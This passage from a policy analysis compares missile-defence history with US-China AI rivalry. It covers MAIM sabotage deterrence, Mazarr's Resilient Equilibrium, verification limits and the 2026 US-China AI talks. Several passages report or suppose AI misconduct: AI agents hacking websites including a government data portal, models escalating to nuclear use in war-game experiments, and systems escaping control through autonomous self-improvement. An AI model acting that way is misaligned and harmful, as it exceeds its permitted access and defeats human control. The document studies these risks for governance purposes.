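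He applies this pattern to armed forces that adopt AI for particular tasks, and does not analyse AGI. A rival's planners might make the same mistakes, since they read many of the same claims, but that goes beyond his argument. If they did, they would prepare too much during the early enthusiasm and too little afterwards. Critics of missile defence mostly warn about preparing too much. With AI, preparing too little is a serious possibility, because the technology may keep improving after a rival has stopped taking it seriously.

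Outsiders can learn more about AI systems than they could about Soviet or American interceptors. Companies publicise their advances to attract customers, and public tests called benchmarks let anyone compare their systems. Competitors can also study a commercial system by using it, which Soviet engineers could not do with a Safeguard interceptor. Some competitors have been accused of training their own systems on a rival system's answers.

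But a benchmark in mathematics or programming does not show whether an AI system can find a submarine. Vaynman and Volpe warn that a visible commercial industry could provide cover for military work. A rival may therefore have a good idea of how capable the leading systems are but know very little about what the other side's armed forces can do with them.

Companies also exaggerate. Mueller advises the country that leads in AI not to oversell the technology's military potential while its rival feels insecure. He doubts that the US government could do much to limit the overselling, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims when seeking investors, and far more people hear those claims. By contrast, the boldest promises about SDI and Golden Dome came from presidents, who could have promised less.

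### Lead time

AI could give rivals even less time to wait for proof than missile defence does. Suppose a country would need five years to put more of its missiles on submarines, and its opponent would need only one year to turn a proven superintelligence into a decisive advantage. The country would have to start four years before the superintelligence was proven. If AI systems could improve themselves quickly, the opponent might need less than a year, and the country would have to start even earlier.

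The opponent may well be unable to move so fast. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a weapon still needs factories, and that an army has to make thousands of small decisions before it can use the weapon well. Mueller's forecast also allows several years for this. A rival could use that time to respond, especially if it could see the factories being built.

The leader may also find it hard to stay ahead. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each important stage in AI at roughly the same time. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models compete well with Western ones on key benchmarks, as evidence that American export controls have not stopped China from catching up.

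Stealing the leader's AI system would help a follower keep up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale for AI companies, on which only the fifth level would protect against the most determined attacks by a powerful state. In 2025 observers generally put the companies at level two or three. A country that can copy the leader's system within months does not need to start its response years in advance. But it would still need enough advanced chips to use what it had stolen, and Delaney notes that China has fewer of them than the United States.

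The fear of being too late is most plausible if AI progresses fast enough to leave rivals behind but slowly enough for them to see it coming. If AI improved slowly, followers could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage, while a rival might not notice a very sudden improvement in time to be alarmed. Delaney thinks China would have time to react if the change took months or years.

Hedging against a rival's AI programme also costs less than hedging against a missile defence, because the investment has other uses. Britain had no other use for Chevaline, but a country that builds data centres and trains AI researchers because it fears a rival can also use them to make its economy more productive. Governments would therefore respond more readily to a rival's AI programme than to a missile defence, even if they thought it likely to fail. But this also makes a response harder to interpret,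 because a government that builds data centres may simply want economic growth.

### Offensive uses and harmful failures

A missile defence that cannot stop warheads may still be able to shoot down satellites. With AI, such uses are much more than a by-product. Software that helps a company organise deliveries could also help an army coordinate drones, and a project that never reached superintelligence could still produce better cyber weapons and targeting. Fearon expects AI to improve both, and he thinks this could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. A rival would then be right to worry about the programme, but because of these military uses rather than for the reason its supporters gave.

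A rival's complaint about an AI programme is also harder to satisfy because AI has so many uses. The ABM Treaty could ban interceptors because the superpowers had no civilian use for them, but no country will give up AI just because part of it might be useful in war. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost the same. To tell them apart, they say, inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets.

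If a government built a very capable AI system and lost control of it, the system could threaten other countries too, whereas a missile interceptor that misses leaves the rival no worse off. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival would be in danger whether the leading country kept control of a superintelligence or lost it. China could therefore fear an American project because it expected the United States to lose control of the system.

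Katzke and Futerman show why a government might accept this danger. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead, exposing China to the 10 percent risk without China's consent. A state that built a useless missile defence imposed no such direct risk on its neighbours.

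Much simpler AI could also do harm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated it as a malfunction. That system did not use modern AI, but Horowitz warns that an AI warning system would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. He adds that officers who trusted it too much might not question it as Petrov did. But he also thinks armed forces have strong reasons to avoid this mistake, since they want their weapons to work and to stay under their control.

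According to Horowitz, countries that trust their second strike have less reason to take such risks. A country that feels vulnerable, as Russia, North Korea or Pakistan might, could be more tempted to automate. By this reasoning, a rival's AI programme could cause an accident even if it produced nothing of military value, by frightening a vulnerable country into relying on unsafe systems of its own. Horowitz does not trace the fear back to a failed programme, so that link is again an inference.

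### What a race says about intentions

Rivals may also ask why a country wants such a technology, as they did about SDI. They can infer little from ordinary AI investment, because almost any rich country would invest in AI for economic reasons. Suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance that its rival is planning aggression. If it thinks an aggressive rival would certainly invest heavily in AI and a peaceful one would do so 95 percent of the time, then learning of the investment raises its estimate only to about 21 percent.

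A secret crash programme run by the armed forces would be more revealing. If the government thought an aggressive rival would start one 60 percent of the time and a peaceful rival only 15 percent of the time, seeing one would raise its estimate of the chance that the rival was aggressive from 20 to 50 percent. These invented numbers show why the form of a programme could matter more to a rival than its budget.

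Public statements could have a similar effect. Katzke and Futerman cite an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese planners could take such words as a statement of American aims, much as Yuri Andropov responded to Reagan's speech on missile defence before there was a programme behind it.

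Foreign governments have to decide whose statements to take seriously. Unlike Reagan, the head of an AI company does not command the armed forces, yet private companies make most of the decisions about AI in the United States. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI that one of these companies had built. That doubt might make them less afraid of an American plan for dominance, though they could still worry about an accident.

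### What Beijing appears to think

Most outside analysts do not think China is behaving like a country that expects to lose a decisive race. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Michael Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, thinks Beijing does not see a decisive moment approaching. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that there was a race to AGI at all, although American politicians and companies increasingly spoke as if there were one.

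One possible reason is that, according to Delaney, influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If so, an American project built on these models might worry them less than Americans imagine. But if the sceptics are wrong, Chinese leaders could be caught unprepared and react in a hurry.

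China may also be content to follow. Mueller describes a strategy in which China lets American companies do the expensive early work, learns from their results through espionage, and concentrates on putting the technology to use. An attack on those companies would then harm China by cutting off its source of ideas. This strategy makes sense only if China expects to stay close behind.

Delaney nonetheless estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. He expects China to become more aware of AI's potential in the coming years and assumes that Chinese spies will follow American progress closely. His estimate is about how China would see a future situation, so it is consistent with the calm that others observe today.

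China has objected to American missile defences for decades, and it condemned Golden Dome before the design was public. The evidence on AI comes mainly from American and European analysts, who have to infer Chinese leaders' views from China's actions. It does not support the claim that the American AI effort has already alarmed Beijing as missile defence did. However, China may have kept its worries to itself, and it took American missile defences seriously long before they could threaten its deterrent.

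### How far the comparison goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of these comparisons point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although it may include one in military AI.

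Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear strategy offers precise terms for describing how rivals react to each other. It can also provide warnings, since a policy that worked with nuclear weapons may fail with AI for reasons worth knowing. Neither use requires AI to behave like a missile defence. But Hatz chose works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear domain, so her review shows how people use the comparison better than it shows how often the comparison misleads them.

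Missile defence also offers only seven main cases, and they are not independent of each other. Safeguard reused Sentinel's equipment, and Golden Dome has revived an idea from SDI. The countries that reacted to them were nearly all nuclear powers that already distrusted the country building the defence. Their reactions varied a great deal. Britain redesigned its missiles because of the Moscow system, while the Soviet Union barely reacted to Safeguard. These cases can show that a failing programme is able to alarm a rival, but not how often this happens or whether it would happen with a technology that both sides also sell to the public.

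Other historical comparisons lead to different conclusions. Hatz mentions a study of the space race that emphasises prestige, and prestige could keep governments competing over AI even if they saw no military threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on electricity and other technologies with many uses to suggest that a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. If AI follows that pattern, a rival that falls behind will have time to catch up and much less reason to fear an American lead than the Soviet Union had to fear SDI.

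## How can states make an uncertain programme less alarming?

A state reassures its rivals most by accepting limits that they can check for themselves and that would delay a dangerous system. In missile defence, limits on radars and testing reassured rivals for a time, while promises about what the systems were for did little and plans for joint work mostly failed. So far, the United States and China have agreed only on promises about AI and ways of staying in touch.

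### Limits on parts, tests and numbers

The ABM Treaty's most useful limits covered the parts of a defence that took longest to build, above all large radars. These limits allowed the United States to object to the Krasnoyarsk radar years before the radar could have helped a nationwide defence.

This works only if the slowest part of the programme is also hard to hide. Ferguson and MacDonald point to "left-of-launch" techniques, such as cyberattacks that stop a missile from taking off. A country could hardly estimate how well a rival's cyberattack would work, and inspectors would have nothing to count. Chinese experts told the two researchers that such techniques would be destabilising.

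Limits on testing address the separate problem that an interceptor built for one job may be able to do another. In 1997 the United States and Russia agreed on a way to separate regional defences, which the ABM Treaty allowed, from national ones. A country could build regional interceptors if it never tested them against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or had a range of more than 3,500 kilometres. Each side could watch the other's tests with its own sensors. The owner would also have remained unsure whether its interceptors could stop an ICBM warhead, which moves at more than 7 kilometres per second.

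The agreement never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty five years later. The US Navy's 2020 test against an ICBM-class target was the kind of test the agreement was meant to prevent.

Statements of purpose, such as the American assurances about GMD, have reassured rivals less, though they can be easier to believe when the number of interceptors fits the stated purpose. Ferguson and MacDonald estimate that a defence against accidental launches alone might need only about a dozen interceptors, so a country that claimed this purpose and built 500 would be hard to believe.

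One Chinese professor said that China "just needs a window for retaliation", which closes as American defences grow. Another wanted the major powers to agree on a ceiling for missile defences, because he thought having none would be as bad as having too many. If the United States accepted a binding ceiling of 44 interceptors and fired four at each target, Chinese planners would have to allow for losing 11 warheads. Without a ceiling, if they thought the United States might have 200 interceptors by the time their new missiles were ready, they would have to allow for losing 50.

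The Chinese experts all doubted that Washington would accept a ceiling. Washington would have good reason to refuse, since a limit high enough for North Korea's missiles today may be too low in ten years. Ferguson and MacDonald also expected Russia and China to stay anxious after a modest limit on ordinary interceptors, because lasers or cyberattacks might replace them.

A state can sometimes reassure rivals, as a treaty would, by placing its defences where they can't reach those rivals' missiles. Interceptors stationed near North Korea that could only hit missiles in the boost phase would be too far away to stop Russian and Chinese ICBMs, which are based deep inland. Moscow and Beijing could confirm this from a map. But North Korea's newer missiles burn out so quickly that such interceptors might not reach them in time.

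### Joint work between Russia and the United States

Russia and the United States tried several times to cooperate on missile warning and defence. Their most successful effort lasted only a few weeks. Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers at an air force base in Colorado monitored American warning data together in case the "millennium bug" caused a false warning of attack.

In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches. The Soviet collapse had left gaps in Russia's warning network, and in 1995 Russian operators had briefly thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an attack. But the centre never opened. The two governments argued over taxes on American equipment and over who would be liable for accidents, and then their relations got worse. Barack Obama and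 Dmitry Medvedev revived the plan in 2009, without result.

The Moscow centre might have prevented a false alarm by telling Russian officers that someone had launched a missile. But it would have done little about Russia's fear of American defences, because it would not have limited how many interceptors the United States could build.

In November 2010, NATO and Russia agreed at a summit in Lisbon to discuss cooperation on missile defence. Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, proposed dividing the work by area. Russia would shoot down missiles crossing its territory towards Europe, and NATO would shoot down those crossing its territory towards Russia. NATO would then not have needed interceptors that could reach far into Russian airspace. NATO refused because it would not leave the defence of its members to an outside country, and instead proposed two separate systems that exchanged data.

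Russia asked for a legally binding guarantee that NATO's interceptors would not threaten its nuclear forces, backed by limits on their number, speed and position. The United States offered a political statement instead. The Senate was very unlikely to approve a treaty limiting missile defences, and American officials did not want to limit a system meant to stop Iran's missiles while those missiles were improving. In 2013 Washington proposed a regular exchange of information about its plans. Putin closed the Kremlin's working group on cooperation that October, and NATO suspended practical cooperation after Russia seized Crimea the following year.

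The talks failed mainly because the two sides wanted to settle different questions. An exchange of data would have shown Russia how many interceptors the United States had and was planning to buy. But Russia wanted to know how many the United States could have ten years later, under another president, and it could have learned that only from an agreed limit.

### Why promises persuade less than limits

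A government with hostile plans can promise restraint as easily as one without them. Suppose a state sees a 20 percent chance that its rival is planning aggression. If aggressive and peaceful rivals would both promise restraint, the promise should not change this estimate. But suppose the rival accepts inspections and a ceiling on its programme, which a peaceful government would do 90 percent of the time and an aggressive one only 30 percent. The estimate should then fall to about 8 percent.

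A limit on a programme helps even if it doesn't show what a state intends, because a state that later changes its mind will need longer to finish a weapon. This matters most when a programme will outlast the government that started it. Reagan's offer to share SDI would have bound nobody after he left office, whereas the ban on space-based defences stayed in force for another 13 years.

Checkable limits have drawbacks. Inspectors may learn secrets, and a country may give up a defence it later needs. The limits can also end, as the ABM Treaty did on six months' notice. An uncheckable promise is quicker to agree and may be all that two hostile governments can manage, but a cautious rival will not plan its forces around it.

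The same difficulty arises with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was only for peaceful use. They conclude that states will want to be able to stop each other's projects.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping the peace through threats of sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to disable its project before it is finished. The paper argues that if every major power knows this, none will make the attempt.

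The main activity that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. The paper gives the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human and is copied 10,000 times. If all the copies could work usefully at once, they would equal a million human researchers. The paper does not assume that progress would speed up nearly as much, but even a tenfold increase would fit ten years of progress into one, and might give a country an unbeatable lead or cause it to lose control of the technology.

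A rival would respond in steps, each more serious than the one before:

1. **Espionage:** reading developers' messages and finding out what they are building.
2. **Covert sabotage:** corrupting training data, or making chips fail more often. Training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, so the victim might not realise that anyone had interfered.
3. **Open cyberattacks:** disabling a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
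4. **Physical attacks:** bombing data centres or power plants, which the authors think would probably be unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities:** threatening things that have nothing to do with AI.

A state probably could not protect itself in time, because building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. The whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

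The proposal borrows directly from the ABM Treaty. Just as the superpowers agreed to stay open to retaliation, states would agree not to fortify their data centres, so that each could still sabotage the other's. The proposal warns that even a rumour of fortification could cause alarm. States would also build large data centres far from cities, explain in advance how they would respond to dangerous projects, and allow inspections to distinguish such projects from ordinary commercial services.

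Despite its name, MAIM relies on acting first, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say it does not matter whether the victim can identify the attacker. They hope MAIM would delay a dangerous race for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

### Objections to MAIM

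Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that anyone could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, especially as there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

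Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is easy to disrupt because the largest data centres are easy to spot, most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The disagreement about targets is partly about how much an attacker needs to achieve. Ending a country's AI work would require hitting many sites, but delaying one training run might only require disabling a single power supply. A short delay would achieve little, though, if the other country repaired the damage and started again.

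MAIM's proponents answer that the problem of poor intelligence comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack on bad evidence anyway. But MAIM asks governments to prepare for sabotage, announce that they are ready to carry it out and treat it as legitimate self-defence, all of which could make such an attack more likely.

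Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how devastating it would have to be, and so far nobody has taken down the power grid. The comparison with AI is weak in one respect, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, but a company could hand a little more of its research to AI systems each month, using the same chips in the same buildings. A rival might have no way to tell when the work had become fully autonomous.

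A fast recursion would make this worse. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks one could finish in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most forecasts it takes months or years. They suggest that if Abecassis is right, states could agree on an earlier warning point, which inspectors would need to check.

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone even if it were credible. A country that gives up its project is certain to lose it, but one that continues loses it only if the sabotage works, so it may as well continue unless the sabotage would do it further harm. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the country down, by pushing it towards less dangerous methods and forcing it to spend money on protection. If the country refused all inspections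 and fortified its data centres, its rivals would have strong evidence of hostile plans.

That last inference is doubtful. A peaceful country also has reasons to protect its data centres, since they hold valuable secrets and terrorists or criminals might attack them. A rival that treated ordinary security as a sign of aggression could start an unnecessary crisis.

American pressure worked in the Krasnoyarsk dispute partly because a written rule covered the radar and satellites could detect the violation. This suggests that threats are more likely to help when both conditions hold, but MAIM would have to work for some time without either. Its supporters hope the threat of sabotage would push states into accepting rules and inspections. It might, but governments that expect sabotage also have a reason to hide their work.

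### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, starts from a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and he thinks its military and economic benefits would often take years to appear. If he is right, no single moment would decide who dominated the world, so nobody would have a good reason to attack in advance. He worries more about a series of smaller dangers, such as terrorists using AI to help make a pathogen, or an AI system escaping control.

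He recommends four things:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would work together on dangers they both fear.
- The United States would improve its intelligence on AI progress in China and elsewhere, and on accidents and misuse.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
- It would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to cripple, by hiding, dispersing and protecting data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing to keep essential services running after an attack.

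Mazarr considers the last of these the most important. He argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's confidence that it could survive an attack and retaliate, and that MAIM reverses this by making the first strike routine.

Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises not to attack to solve the problem on their own, but sees such promises as a base for further steps. Resilience is more reassuring because it does not depend on the other side's good faith. A country that can survive sabotage has less reason to panic about it, just as a country with missile submarines can wait to find out whether a warning of attack is false.

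But some of his measures work against each other. If both countries hide and disperse their data centres, each will find it harder to learn what the other is doing. Heavy investment to avoid falling behind may also look like an attempt to get ahead, and if each country insisted on a small lead for safety, they would be racing each other.

MAIM and Resilient Equilibrium give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Whether a protected data centre is more like a defended missile silo or a defended city depends on what it can produce. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, protecting the project would look like preparation for a first strike, but if AI improves gradually, the same protection would guard an important industry. Neither country can be sure which is true, and they may not agree.

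### What could an AI treaty count?

The ABM Treaty could limit launchers, interceptors and radars because each side could count the other's. Some later treaties needed better instruments. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would show in advance whether an AI system was dangerous. Researchers are trying to work out how such systems work inside, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

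An AI treaty would therefore have to limit things around the system, or the ways in which armed forces use it.

| What a treaty could limit | What inspectors could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory output, sales and the chips at declared sites | Smuggled chips, and what the legal ones are doing |
| Data centres | Size, power supply and cooling | The work going on inside |
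| Training runs | Records of computing, if the owner gives access | Runs at secret sites, or false records |
| Military uses | Written rules, training and exercises | Software that the owner changes after the visit |

Data centres are the closest match to the treaty's radars. They are large and slow to build, and satellites can spot them. But one that trains a dangerous system may look the same as one that answers customers' questions. A limit on size would therefore restrict ordinary business too, and governments want more data centres. President Trump said in November 2026 that he would keep pushing for their construction in the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

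Chips are easier to hide than buildings, but they come from a few highly specialised factories, so officials could track them from the start. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes adding features that report a chip's location. A limit on chips would slow a country's AI training but wouldn't restrict what it could eventually train, because it could run fewer chips for longer. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations if they ran at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days. A country allowed only 25,000 of the same chips could do the same work in 400 days.

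The 300-day delay might be valuable because it would give rivals more time to respond, but it would shrink as methods improved. If better software halved the computing needed every year, after two years the smaller group of chips could train an equivalent system in 100 days. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, whereas the ABM Treaty's limit of 100 interceptors lasted for decades.

A ban on fully autonomous AI research would address more directly the danger that worries supporters of MAIM. Like the ABM Treaty's limits on testing, it would restrict an activity, and inspectors would have to look inside data centres to check it. Companies and governments would fear for their secrets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that an AI system could do the inspection, examining code and commands on site and reporting only whether the data centre was obeying the rules, though they call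 the idea speculative. Both countries would also have to trust the inspecting software and agree on who wrote it and who could change it.

Limits on military uses would affect business least, but they may be the hardest to verify. If a rule required a person to approve every attack, an inspector could confirm that there was an approval button, but not that an officer in a war would think before pressing it. The rule could still be worth having. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five AI language models made decisions for imaginary countries. All of them showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases some chose nuclear weapons.

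Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for a formal AI arms control treaty, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which make each side's activities clearer without limiting them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started taking such measures. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they began a new dialogue led by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next exchange by November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence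 Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry's name for them is the China-US AI Dialogue.

Like the planned Moscow centre, the incident channel is meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has admitted that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents got into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would do this.

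A channel is of limited use until the two sides agree on what to report. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the November talks should define what counts as a serious risk, set deadlines for reporting incidents, and decide what information to share and what should happen if a country fails to report. With these rules, each government could check whether the other had kept its promise to talk, at least after an incident had become public.

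Similarly, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced AI systems before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would not limit either country's AI development, but shared tests could later help inspectors agree on what they were measuring.

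Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the meeting. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

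TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said which operations count as major, how much a person must do, or how anyone would check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on an AI system's recommendations. The agreement is therefore a declaration of intent, like the American statements about GMD. It might still help officers in both countries argue against automating dangerous decisions.

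The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details. Three days before the meeting, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the two governments would keep competing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

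It is unclear whether the formal dialogue led by Bessent and He, due by November, took place. The presidents' talk about AI in Shenzhen was a separate event. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it as planned for that month. Abiri wanted the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system.

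The United States has begun to ask its companies for something similar, though only through a voluntary accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies agreed in early December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also promised to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, partly to stop AI systems from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. The White House did not say that foreign governments would see the auditors' findings, so Beijing would have to take the results on trust.
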